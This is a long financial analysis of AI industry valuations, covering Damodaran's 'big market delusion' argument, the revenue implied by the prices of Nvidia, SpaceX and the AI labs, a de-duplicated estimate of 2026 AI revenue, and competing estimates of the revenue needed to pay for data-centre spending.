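Damodaran's explanation of why such overpricing should happen is more persuasive than his numbers for advertising. He introduced it with a story about frozen yogurt shops. After a holiday in California, his family found only one shop within five miles of their New Jersey home, and his children suggested that he open another. A few years later there were 25. Each owner had seen the same gap in the market, and apparently none had allowed enough for others trying to fill it.

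In *The Big Market Delusion*, Cornell and Damodaran (2020) apply this to whole industries. A large new market attracts entrepreneurs and investors who are overconfident about their own chances, and the companies become overpriced as a group until prices fall. Cautious people seldom start or finance new companies, so overconfident people are overrepresented. Investors also tend to price young companies on measures such as users or subscribers, so they may never have to estimate what market share a company needs to justify its price.

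Suppose five companies are competing in a market where one will end up worth $1 trillion and the others nothing. If their chances are equal, each is worth $200 billion, ignoring the time investors have to wait. If each company's backers think it has a 40% chance, they will value it at $400 billion, and the five valuations will total $2 trillion. Any one of the companies could plausibly have a 40% chance, but the five chances can't add up to more than 100%.

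In his slides *The Macro Delusion*, Damodaran (2015) argues that unbiased entrepreneurs would notice the competition and lower their estimates, and some would drop out. If entrepreneurs are overconfident, he expects total revenue to grow more slowly than investors hoped, competition to reduce margins, and growth to require more investment. He also predicts that overpricing will be worst in large, young markets where the winner takes most of the revenue.

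Online retail in 1999 fits this account well. That year, 295 internet companies went public on American stock markets, making up more than 60% of all new listings. An index of a hundred young internet companies rose 250% in a year, and the companies' combined value reached $2.9 trillion in early 2000. More than two-thirds of the listed online retailers later failed. Amazon survived, but its shares fell 90%.

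Cannabis companies' valuations rose and fell even faster. In October 2018, as Canada legalised recreational use, the ten largest companies were together worth more than $48 billion. Tilray was worth over $13 billion with revenue of $28 million. Within about a year, cannabis shares had lost more than half their value, and Tilray had lost 81%. Cornell and Damodaran think investors ignored both future competitors and illegal sellers, who could undercut the legal ones.

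These cases show that investors can badly overprice a new industry, but adding up implied revenue might not have exposed the problem. Damodaran's summary of the paper doesn't give total implied revenue for either industry, so the following is a rough estimate for cannabis. At a 10% return, $48 billion grows to $85 billion by 2024. If the companies then sold for 15 times their after-tax profit and kept 19 cents of each dollar of revenue after tax, they would need about $30 billion in revenue. The more conservative forecasters expected worldwide sales of $70 billion that year. The implied revenue would therefore have fit within the forecast market, and a sceptic would have needed other reasons to doubt that ten companies could capture more than 40% of worldwide sales.

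The check wrongly signalled overpricing in advertising and would probably have missed it in cannabis. Overconfidence may still have affected both markets, because a wrong estimate of a market's size can hide overpricing as easily as it can falsely suggest it.

### What Nvidia's price implies

In November 2025, Damodaran's *Trillion Dollar Market Caps* applied a simpler version of his method to the world's most valuable companies. Nvidia, which had recently been worth $5 trillion, kept 53.01% of its revenue as net profit. Its return on equity (yearly profit as a share of shareholders' capital) had averaged 64.44% over five years.

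Damodaran assumed that profits would grow by 4% a year forever. With a return on equity of 64.44%, Nvidia can grow that fast by reinvesting about 6% of its profit (4 divided by 64.44). That leaves shareholders 49.7 cents of each dollar of revenue, or 51.7 cents a year later. A payment that grows by 4% forever is worth next year's amount divided by the difference between the return investors want and 4%. Damodaran suggests that investors want 9% to 12% from riskier shares, and 9% reproduces his figures. Dividing 51.7 cents by 5% (9% minus 4%) gives $10.34 of market value for each dollar of yearly revenue, so a $5 trillion valuation requires yearly revenue of about $483 billion.

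This assumes that Nvidia already has the revenue. If it takes five years to reach that revenue and pays shareholders 2% a year in the meantime, their shares have to grow in value by the other 7% a year, and the revenue required rises to $678 billion. Margins matter even more. A company with a 5% net margin and a 10% return on equity would need about $8 trillion in revenue to be worth $5 trillion, even if it already had that revenue.

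By the time Damodaran was writing, Nvidia's value had fallen to $4.3 trillion. To justify that value, the company needed about $590 billion in revenue by 2030, or growth of about 26% a year. He thought this was plausible but doubted that it was probable, because competitors were likely to cut into both growth and margins. Tesla's price was harder to justify. At its net margin of 5.31%, it needed more than $2.2 trillion in revenue within five years, or growth of 86% a year. Tesla optimists would answer that robots and self-driving cars will earn much higher margins than its current cars do.

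Adding Nvidia's implied revenue to its customers' implied revenue would count some of the same money more than once. The advertising test mostly avoided this problem because the companies in it sold the same product. The equivalent test for AI is to compare the labs with each other, or the chip makers with each other.

### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion

A company can make almost any valuation look modest by claiming a large enough market. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI lab xAI in February 2026, estimates its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion. AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of this, or more than a fifth of world GDP, even though the estimate excludes China and Russia. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025.

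| Part of the claimed AI market | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Enterprise applications | 22,700 |
| AI infrastructure | 2,400 |
| Consumer subscriptions | 760 |
| Digital advertising | 600 |

GroupM expected digital advertising to total $699 billion worldwide in 2024, including China, so the $600 billion in SpaceX's advertising row covers roughly the whole market outside China and Russia. Most of that money already goes to Google, Meta and a few others. SpaceX could sell a lot of advertising and still earn far less than $600 billion from it. The infrastructure row may also overlap with the applications row.

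SpaceX warns investors in its prospectus "not to place undue reliance" on its statements about market size. To turn an addressable market into a valuation, an investor has to estimate SpaceX's market share, its margin and how much it must spend first. In June 2026, in an interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*, Damodaran said he would accept an AI market of $5 trillion or $6 trillion, but not $26 trillion. He expected low margins because serving more customers requires more data centres and electricity, whereas an extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing. He valued SpaceX at $1.3 trillion. The company had gone public at $1.8 trillion the week before and was trading at about $2.7 trillion by the time of the interview.

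Suppose investors want a 12% annual return from SpaceX and receive no cash for five years, after which the company has a 10% net margin, a 20% return on equity and 4% growth. By Damodaran's method, a $2.7 trillion valuation then implies revenue of about $4.6 trillion. That is about 245 times SpaceX's total revenue in 2025, but only 16% of the market it claims, so the implied revenue fits easily within that market. If Damodaran's figure for the size of the AI market replaces SpaceX's, the company would need well over half of all its markets combined.

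SpaceX's plan to rent out computing capacity also competes with its plan to run its own AI models. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, but either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Damodaran compared this to a manufacturer that promises to win a large market share while renting two-thirds of its factory to its biggest rivals. SpaceX says it has enough capacity for both, but an investor can't assume that the same chips will both earn rent from Anthropic and run SpaceX's own models.

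### When high prices fit together

Damodaran argues that AI is another big market delusion, and that the labs are its most visible example. In November 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, Anthropic at $350 billion and xAI at $230 billion. Counting the AI labs inside larger companies, he put the labs' total value at $1.5 trillion or more, on combined revenue of less than $100 billion. He concluded that the market was too small to support them all, but didn't calculate the revenue they needed or the size of the market.

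Damodaran's method gives very different answers depending on the assumptions. Suppose the labs pay investors nothing for five years, then grow by 4% a year with a 20% return on equity. If investors want a 9% annual return and the labs reach a 20% net margin, a combined valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about $690 billion in revenue by 2030. If investors want 12% and the margin is 10%, it implies $2.5 trillion. Bain estimates that existing AI products will bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion in revenue in 2031, which is between those two figures. The labs' valuations in late 2025 could therefore all have been reasonable at once if their margins turned out high, and Damodaran's case against them rests largely on his view that margins won't be high.

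Investors may also have already priced in the failure of most of the labs. In that case, the labs' combined implied revenue only has to fit within the expected market size.

Anyone adding up the AI revenue that valuations imply also has to decide how much of the share price of companies such as Alphabet and Amazon depends on AI. Damodaran thinks Google's Gemini models explain some of Alphabet's rise in 2025, but he doesn't say how much. If the rest of the business justifies the price, Alphabet's AI revenue could disappoint without making its shares a bad investment. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business that could justify their valuations in the same way.

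## How much does the AI industry earn today, counted once?

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest AI labs by revenue, together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Published estimates for the whole industry in 2025 ranged from $37 billion to almost $1.5 trillion, mostly because they counted different things.

### What the labs have earned

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because it had to disclose them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). An amendment to the filing on November 2 added the third quarter of 2026, when revenue reached $17.0 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). The quarterly figures are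 unaudited.

OpenAI has delayed any public listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so its figures come out through investors and the press. It told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Bloomberg put second-quarter revenue at about $6.7 billion, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

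| | Anthropic ($ billion) | OpenAI ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | – |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | about 6.7 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Second and third quarters together | 28.5 | about 16.7 |
| Third quarter times four | 67.8 | 40.0 |
| Latest run rate | 80 (end of October) | 50 (end of September) |

The first four rows show recognised revenue, which a company has earned by delivering what it sold. Run-rate revenue is much higher because both companies are growing fast. Anthropic earned about $35 billion in the twelve months to September, roughly half of what it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic left its October run rate blank in the amended filing, and the $80 billion in the table is an estimate from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra.

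Anthropic's earlier run-rate claims are consistent with the filing. Futurum Group lists them as $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and $47 billion by the end of May. Recognised revenue, annualised by multiplying each quarter by four, was $18.9 billion in the first quarter and $46.2 billion in the second, no lower than you would expect from those claims.

OpenAI's run rate is less certain. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that it was revised from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of accounting treatment. A $70 billion run rate means $5.8 billion a month, but OpenAI earned only $10 billion in the quarter, so the $50 billion figure is much easier to believe.

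Anthropic's revenue also looks larger beside OpenAI's because it counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, including the share those companies keep. In 2025 Anthropic sold $2.16 billion through Amazon and Google, or 47% of its revenue. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, by 龙, cites a Reuters calculation that the two companies kept about $351 million of this, or 16 cents per dollar. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions. The share Amazon and Google kept was less than 8% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but the same proportion of third-quarter revenue would be $1.3 billion, or over $5 billion annualized.

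That isn't enough to put OpenAI ahead. Even if all of Anthropic's third-quarter sales had gone through cloud providers that took 16%, it would have kept $14.2 billion. Anthropic's method is also better for measuring what end customers pay, because it counts the full price.

### Why published totals differ fortyfold

In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, the analyst Dubach (2026) tried to explain why estimates of the AI market for 2025 differ so much. Gartner's estimate of $1.478 trillion includes the full price of any device with an AI feature, so a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200. IDC's estimate of $307 billion leaves out consumer devices but includes services and some hardware. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 people who make technology decisions at American companies and estimated that such companies spent $37 billion on generative AI.

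Dubach also added up the AI revenue of 68 suppliers as of May 2026 and got $123 billion after removing overlaps. Securities filings or dollar figures from executives of listed companies supported only $63.2 billion to $72.5 billion of revenue.

His reconciliation is useful, but it leaves $82 billion unexplained. To get from Gartner's total to IDC's, he removes $389 billion of devices, $200 billion of services, $268 billion of servers and $232 billion of software and other items. These come to $1.089 trillion, but the gap between the two totals is $1.171 trillion.

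To get from $307 billion to $123 billion, he removes:

- $40 billion to $60 billion of resellers' margins
- $60 billion to $80 billion of consulting
- $20 billion to $30 billion of regional price differences
- $15 billion to $25 billion of AI revenue at listed companies that don't give a dollar figure

The midpoints add up to $165 billion, while the gap is $184 billion. That is within his ranges, but towards the top of them.

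The two totals also cover different periods. IDC's is for 2025, but Dubach counts Anthropic at its spring 2026 pace of $19 billion a year. Anthropic earned $4.6 billion in 2025, so using that figure would lower his total and widen the gap. He also removes some money that customers spent on AI, such as resellers' margins on AI software. The $123 billion is therefore closer to what AI suppliers receive than to what customers spend.

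There is a more serious problem with the $63.2 billion. Dubach reaches it by leaving out revenue without good documentation, including $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic. He also subtracts $11 billion from Microsoft's AI sales because they overlap with OpenAI's, and says he removes another $7 billion for Amazon's and Google's overlap with Anthropic. These deductions would make sense if the labs were in the total. With the labs left out, nobody is counting that money twice, and subtracting it removes it completely. The total should therefore be $11 billion to $18 billion higher. (It is hard to tell from his components whether he really took off the $7 billion.)

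The $72.5 billion total adds the margins of companies that build AI servers, such as Dell, and part of the revenue of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Dubach puts the server makers' contribution alone at $10.75 billion, more than the $9.3 billion difference between his two totals.

Dubach meant these figures for lenders, who want to rely only on well-documented revenue, but the figures went out of date within months. Anthropic's revenue is now in a securities filing, and at its third-quarter pace it exceeds the entire $63.2 billion.

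### The same dollar at several companies

Labs pass much of their revenue on to the companies that supply their computers. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter very critical of the AI industry, cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman for the figure that OpenAI will spend around $50 billion on computing in 2026. If Anthropic keeps spending at its third-quarter pace, the two labs' combined bill will be almost $90 billion a year.

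The hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, also sell AI products and services. In May 2026 Microsoft's AI sales were running at $37 billion a year and those of Amazon's cloud business at $15 billion, on Dubach's figures. The labs' bills could account for all of that, though the labs also pay Google, Oracle, SpaceX and others, and the dates don't match exactly. Dubach deducts at most $18 billion for overlap, which he describes as resale of the labs' models. If the hyperscalers' AI sales also include computers that the labs rent, he has deducted too little.

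SpaceX's deal to supply computing to Anthropic is worth $3.75 billion a quarter, more than SpaceX's whole AI business earned in 2025. Anyone who treats the two companies only as competitors and adds SpaceX's 2026 AI revenue to Anthropic's will count a lot of money from Anthropic's customers twice.

Applications also lead to double counting, at the other end of the chain. The coding tool Cursor had annualised revenue of $3 billion in the spring, and some of that pays for models from the labs. The share is hard to estimate, partly because Cursor has also built its own model from one released by the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied $8.3 billion, about a quarter of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. If all five build Claude into products they sell, their own customers' payments already include that $8.3 billion.

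### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Amazon is both a supplier to Anthropic and one of its largest investors. Its stake was worth roughly $74 billion on paper in April, and it has since invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. If Amazon invests $20 billion and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's computers, Amazon will report $20 billion in revenue that no end customer paid for.

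Other suppliers have similar arrangements. The holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares are "primarily strategic business partners", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips, which it leases to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nvidia has agreed to buy $30 billion of cloud computing from companies that buy its chips, according to Where's Your Ed At.

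An investment isn't revenue for the lab that receives it, so these deals don't inflate a total based on what the labs' customers pay. They can inflate the suppliers' sales, and the risk is greater with OpenAI than with Anthropic. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网, so customers paid for less than half of its roughly $21 billion in costs.

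### Who the cloud backlog comes from

A few labs also account for much of the revenue that cloud companies have under contract. Anthropic's amended filing lists $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Half falls due before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. Anthropic must make minimum payments to three cloud companies even if it leaves the capacity idle. According to Sean, these minimums are $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft.

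Amazon's $110 billion is about 19% of the $578 billion backlog of contracted sales that its cloud business reported at the end of September. Where's Your Ed At estimated in the spring that Anthropic and OpenAI together made up about half of the backlog at Google, Amazon and Microsoft. One of those two customers still loses more than it earns.

The labs have far less contracted revenue of their own. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, and Anthropic had promised its suppliers about 65 times that much. Most of Anthropic's large customers can cut their spending at any time.

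Anthropic can probably pay what it owes in the near term. It has to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September, slightly more than its annualised third-quarter revenue, and it has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Later payments depend on future sales. The hyperscalers have to deliver the capacity before they can collect payment, and Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft contract that Microsoft doesn't deliver.

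### AI that nobody buys separately

Some of the money earned from AI is never counted as AI revenue. If Google sells an advertisement beside a search answer written by its Gemini model, the income counts as search revenue. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and any income from them counts as OpenAI's revenue. The two sales are nearly identical, but an industry total built from AI companies' revenue would include only OpenAI's.

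American accounting rules don't require companies to report AI as a separate business, so outsiders often can't tell how much of a software company's revenue comes from AI. Dubach estimates that companies that mention AI revenue without giving a figure earn $15 billion to $25 billion from it, but this is a guess and covers only part of the unreported revenue.

The effect on advertising could be larger. GroupM forecast worldwide digital advertising of $758 billion for 2025. If AI raised that by 1%, it would add $7.6 billion a year, and a 5% increase would add $38 billion, almost as much as OpenAI's annualised third-quarter revenue. But measuring the percentage would require knowing what advertisers would have spent without AI. Some gains also cancel out. If better targeting persuades a shoe company to move its budget from Google to Meta, Meta earns more because of AI, but the two companies'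 combined revenue stays the same.

Companies can also use their own models to cut costs, which raises profit without raising revenue. Both effects could help Google and Meta pay for their own data centres, but they don't help OpenAI or Anthropic pay their suppliers.

### One total

The table estimates how much end customers pay for AI per year, at roughly the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The hyperscaler estimates start from the $52 billion of AI sales at Microsoft and Amazon. The high estimate subtracts only Dubach's $11 billion of overlap with OpenAI. The low estimate assumes that labs account for half of the sales, as they may for the backlog.

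Dubach counts $22 billion for companies such as Palantir, IBM, Alibaba and Baidu and for smaller software products. He estimates that up to $12 billion of his AI revenue total comes from older, non-generative AI, so the low figure excludes that amount.

For smaller labs and start-ups, the high figure is based on an estimate in Where's Your Ed At that OpenAI and Anthropic earn 89% of all AI start-up revenue. If that still holds, the others earn about $13 billion. The low figure is based on the $3.7 billion that Dubach found at AI application start-ups and the assumption that half of it goes to those two labs.

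| Source of revenue | Low ($ billion a year) | High ($ billion a year) | How firm is it? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Anthropic | 68 | 68 | Firm: securities filing, unaudited |
| OpenAI | 40 | 40 | Fairly firm: figures given to investors |
| Microsoft's and Amazon's AI sales, without the labs | 26 | 41 | Weak: May figures, and the labs' share is a guess |
| Other listed companies | 10 | 22 | Weak: May figures, and some overlap with the labs is likely |
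| Smaller labs and start-ups | 2 | 13 | Weak: based on outside estimates |
| AI sales without a published figure | 0 | 25 | A guess |
| **Total** | **146** | **209** | About $108 billion is fairly firm or better |
| Extra advertising revenue due to AI | not counted | not counted | Unknown |

The total could already be out of date. Using the labs' latest run rates would add about $22 billion, and in May Microsoft and Amazon reported AI growth of 100% to 170% a year. The total also leaves out consulting and most resellers' margins. But customers have not yet paid this much in any twelve-month period. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $45 billion from April to September 2026, compared with the $54 billion they would earn in half a year at the pace in the table.

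## How much revenue would pay for the data centres?

In the third quarter of 2026, customers were paying for AI at an annual rate of roughly $146 billion to $209 billion. Estimates of what they would have to pay to justify the data centres run from about $300 billion to $6 trillion a year. These estimates differ less than they appear to, because they cover different years of capital spending and count different companies' revenue.

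Each one is an estimate of required revenue, the revenue that would repay a given amount of capex at a stated rate of return.

### Doubling twice

The venture capitalist David Cahn has repeated the same calculation since September 2023, most recently in *AI's $1.5T Question* (dcahn, 2026). He starts with Nvidia's data-centre sales at the annual rate he expects by the fourth quarter, which is roughly $375 billion for 2026. He doubles that to about $750 billion to include buildings, power equipment and everything else in a data centre. He then doubles it again to give the cloud company and the company selling the AI product a combined 50% margin, which brings the revenue needed from end customers to about $1.5 trillion.

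Cahn's estimate of the revenue needed was $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024 and $840 billion in June 2025. Each figure is the total needed over the equipment's lifetime to pay for one year's capital spending. His estimate for 2026 is $1.5 trillion, so if the equipment lasts five years, customers have to pay an average of $300 billion a year for it, in addition to paying for equipment bought in other years. The four estimates add up to $3.1 trillion, and Cahn puts the total since the launch of ChatGPT at about $3 trillion.

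Cahn gets the same $1.5 trillion by doubling the hyperscalers' expected capex for 2026. The match supports the first doubling in the Nvidia version, but not the 50% margin, which is used in both. He expects the Nvidia version to become too low because it leaves out the cost of other companies' chips and the recent jump in memory prices.

Cahn's first estimate was that the industry needed $200 billion in revenue over the equipment's whole life. Customers now pay about that much each year, but the requirement has grown more than sevenfold since 2023, so revenue still falls short.

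### A quarter of revenue

In *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), Bain estimated that new data centres would cost about $500 billion a year. Cloud companies can sustain capital spending of about 25% of revenue, so Bain multiplied the cost by four to get the revenue required, $2 trillion a year by 2030.

Bain then supposed that companies moved all the computing they still run on their own premises to the cloud, and that they spent on data centres what they saved by using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research. That still left a gap of $800 billion a year.

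A year later, expected capex had tripled to $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, and the required revenue had tripled to $6 trillion. Existing uses of AI would supply at most 30% of this revenue. Quinn (2026), in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*, argues that AI therefore has to create new sources of growth as well as raise productivity. The table gives Bain's figures from 金融界's *贝恩最新研究：AI基建狂潮须6万亿美元年收入托底* (2026), with the last revenue source calculated as the remainder.

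| Source of revenue in 2031 | $ billion a year |
|---|---:|
| Consumer AI: subscriptions and advertising | 200–400 |
| AI sold to businesses | 1,000–1,400 |
| Advertising in chatbots and AI search | 100–200 |
| Self-driving vehicles, drones and other automation | 400 |
| Robots, simulations and digital copies of factories | 900 |
| Products that don't exist yet | 2,700–3,400 |
| **Required** | **6,000** |

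About half the revenue has to come from products nobody sells today. Bain's examples include drugs for rare diseases, mental health support, new battery materials and automated scientific research.

Some of the other rows look too high as well. The consumer row already includes advertising, so it may overlap with the chatbot row. Bain also expects AI to replace much of ordinary web search, and Google gets no extra money for data centres when it moves an advertisement from a search page to a chatbot.

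The $900 billion for robots and simulations depends on them cutting research and manufacturing costs by 10%. If $900 billion is the amount customers would save, AI companies would earn far less, because a car maker gains nothing by paying $100 million to save $100 million. If AI companies charged a third of the savings, they would earn $300 billion, and the unexplained revenue would rise by $600 billion.

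### Why growth changes the ratio

The 25% ratio is harder to apply to a fast-growing industry. Suppose each dollar of equipment brings in 80 cents a year for five years. A company that spends a steady $100 billion a year on equipment will have $500 billion of it running and $400 billion a year of revenue, so its capex is 25% of revenue.

Now suppose the company has been increasing its capex by 50% a year and has just reached $100 billion. It has only about $260 billion of equipment, most of it new. Its revenue is $208 billion, so capex is 48% of revenue, even though every machine is as profitable as before. For the same reason, Bain's ratio shouldn't be applied to 2026. Bain expects the five largest spenders to invest $780 billion this year, and at that ratio their spending would imply $3.1 trillion of revenue.

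Spending should grow more slowly by 2031. Going from $780 billion to $1.5 trillion takes growth of about 14% a year. If 25% is the right ratio of spending to revenue for a company with level spending, the equivalent at 14% growth is 32%, and the required revenue falls from $6 trillion to $4.7 trillion.

But Bain took its ratio from cloud companies that were themselves growing. If their capex was rising by 30% a year, the same adjustment raises the required revenue to $7.4 trillion. Cloud companies sell databases, security and other software as well as computing, so they may need more revenue per dollar of equipment than a company that mostly rents out chips.

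### Goldman's yearly bill

Goldman Sachs published a more detailed calculation in September 2026. It forecasts that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX will spend $1.73 trillion on AI computing in 2026 and 2027. To earn a 15% return, the six companies need about $1.42 trillion in revenue from 2028 through 2030, according to 赵, in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*

That is less than they will have spent, because Goldman counts only three years of revenue and the equipment lasts longer. Goldman assumes that chips, servers and networking, which make up 70% of the spending, last five years, and that land and buildings last 15. At $42 billion per gigawatt, the spending buys about 41 GW of capacity, and each gigawatt costs $836 million a year to run.

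| Yearly item | How to get it | $ billion |
|---|---|---:|
| Depreciation of chips and other hardware | $1.21 trillion over 5 years | 242 |
| Depreciation of land and buildings | $518 billion over 15 years | 35 |
| Running costs | 41 GW at $836 million each | 34 |
| Operating profit before tax | leaves $129.5 billion after tax | 164 |
| **Required revenue** | | **474** |

(The items add up to $475 billion because of rounding.)

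Three years at this rate come to $1.42 trillion. To break even, the companies would need about $310 billion in revenue a year. Ryan Hammond, another Goldman analyst, gave clients a break-even figure of about $300 billion, according to 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026).

The 15% return is less demanding than it sounds. Goldman applies it to average annual capex, $863 billion, as 张 explains in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？* The resulting profit of $129.5 billion is only 7.5% of the full $1.73 trillion.

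Using the smaller amount is partly justified, because equipment loses value every year and so the companies have less capital tied up over time. A cash-flow calculation that allows for this gives a return of about 10.5% a year. It assumes that revenue starts as soon as the companies have spent the money and that the buildings are still worth their book value after five years. To earn 15% a year on the full $1.73 trillion, by Goldman's definition of profit, the companies would need about $638 billion in revenue a year instead of $474 billion.

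Goldman's capex forecast may also be too low. For the five companies that were already public, analysts have raised their forecasts for the two years by 66% since the start of 2026, from $1.14 trillion to $1.89 trillion. According to 李's *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?*, Morgan Stanley expects just four of them to spend $917 billion on data centres in 2026 and $1.47 trillion in 2027. Some of that spending may be for ordinary cloud services, but if all of it had to meet Goldman's target, the three-year requirement would be almost $2 trillion.

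### If chips last three years

In Goldman's calculation, more than half of the required revenue goes to depreciation, so the total depends heavily on how long chips last. The table shows the total for other chip lifetimes, with everything else unchanged.

| Life of chips and other hardware | Yearly depreciation, including buildings ($ billion) | Required revenue ($ billion a year) |
|---|---:|---:|
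| 6 years | 236 | 434 |
| 5 years (Goldman) | 276 | 474 |
| 4 years | 337 | 535 |
| 3 years | 437 | 636 |

All these lifetimes have some support. Amazon says its servers last five or six years. Wccftech reported that Morgan Stanley assumed a four-year life in an earlier model of a 100-megawatt data centre. Some sceptics argue for three years, partly because Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips every year.

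If chips last three years instead of five, Goldman's companies need more revenue each year but less in total. They need $1.91 trillion over three years, compared with $2.37 trillion over five, because they pay for fewer years of electricity and collect fewer years of profit. But they then have to buy new chips two years sooner, and customers have to pay for those as well.

A chip can also lose most of its value while still working. 费's *怎么看待AI大回调，大摩120页研报深度解读* describes a Morgan Stanley estimate of the profit from selling tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. Data centres with Nvidia's Blackwell chips keep about 58% of their token revenue as profit, and those with chips two generations newer should keep about 90%. The owners of the newer data centres could therefore cut prices by about 75% and still keep 58% of their revenue as profit.

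Owners of Blackwell chips would have to match those prices. In another Morgan Stanley model, a gigawatt of Blackwell chips earns $22.9 billion a year in rent and costs $7.6 billion a year, including about $2 billion for electricity and other running costs. If rents also fell by 75%, the gigawatt would earn $5.7 billion a year. That would cover the running costs, so the owner would keep the chips running, but it would not be enough to cover depreciation as well.

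An owner's return depends heavily on when the rent falls. An owner who had charged the full rent for two years would have recovered the cost of building the data centre, ignoring tax. Amazon estimates that its servers and networking equipment break even after about three years, so on that estimate, equipment that lasted three years would return Amazon's money with no profit.

### What a gigawatt costs

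Goldman's figure of $42 billion per gigawatt is much higher than estimates from a year earlier. S&P Global (2026) puts the cost at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt as of September 2025. Dina reported that Bain expects companies to spend $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion on nearly 150 gigawatts by 2030, or $33 billion to $43 billion per gigawatt.

More expensive chips explain much of the increase. Nvidia says it earns about $25 billion per gigawatt from Blackwell and will earn about $40 billion from Rubin, the next generation. Goldman allows only about $29 billion per gigawatt for all computing hardware, so its average depends on companies also buying a lot of cheaper chips. Morgan Stanley estimates that a gigawatt built with Blackwell costs about twice as much as one built with Google's or Amazon's own chips, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Costs Twice As Much*. Morgan Stanley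 expects such custom chips to make up 66% of new capacity in 2028, up from 34% in 2025.

A higher cost per gigawatt hardly changes the revenue that Goldman's companies need, because they would spend the same $1.73 trillion on fewer gigawatts. They would need about $482 billion a year if a gigawatt cost $34 billion, and $468 billion if it cost $51 billion. But the cost matters a great deal to a company that has promised a certain number of gigawatts. Bain's 150 GW would cost at most $4.5 trillion at S&P Global's 2025 prices and $6.3 trillion at Goldman's.

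### What a gigawatt earns

Goldman's target works out at $11.6 billion a year per gigawatt. Whether that is ambitious depends on how much customers will pay, and estimates of that vary widely.

卜's *帐算的过来！大摩：推理时代，生成式AI资本回报率或达25-50%* describes Morgan Stanley's rental model. It assumes that a one-gigawatt data centre holds about 410,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and that customers rent each one 75% of the time for $8.50 an hour, which gives $22.9 billion in revenue a year. The bank also modelled companies that sell access to their own AI models. They earn $30.4 billion per gigawatt if they own the data centre and $40.5 billion if they rent it.

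Actual deals and other forecasts cover an even wider range. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, uses $3 per chip-hour as a conservative rent, or about $12 billion per gigawatt a year, but says scarce capacity available soon can cost up to $50 billion. Google pays SpaceX about that higher rate, renting about 110,000 chips for $920 million a month, by Morgan Stanley's estimate in the Miami Herald's *Morgan Stanley sees monetization potential in Google AI spending*. Yet the bank's forecasts for Google's cloud business implied only about $14 billion of extra revenue for each gigawatt added in 2027.

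| Estimate | Who receives the money | $ billion per GW a year |
|---|---|---:|
| Goldman: no profit | Data-centre owner | 7.6 |
| Goldman: 15% target | Data-centre owner | 11.6 |
| SemiAnalysis: rent at $3 an hour | Data-centre owner | 12 |
| Morgan Stanley: Google's cloud in 2027 | Data-centre owner | 14 |
| Morgan Stanley: rent at $8.50 an hour | Data-centre owner | 22.9 |
| Google's deal with SpaceX | Data-centre owner | 50 |
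| Morgan Stanley: models on owned computers | AI company | 30.4 |
| Morgan Stanley: models on rented computers | AI company | 40.5 |
| SemiAnalysis: models on rented computers | AI company | over 100 |

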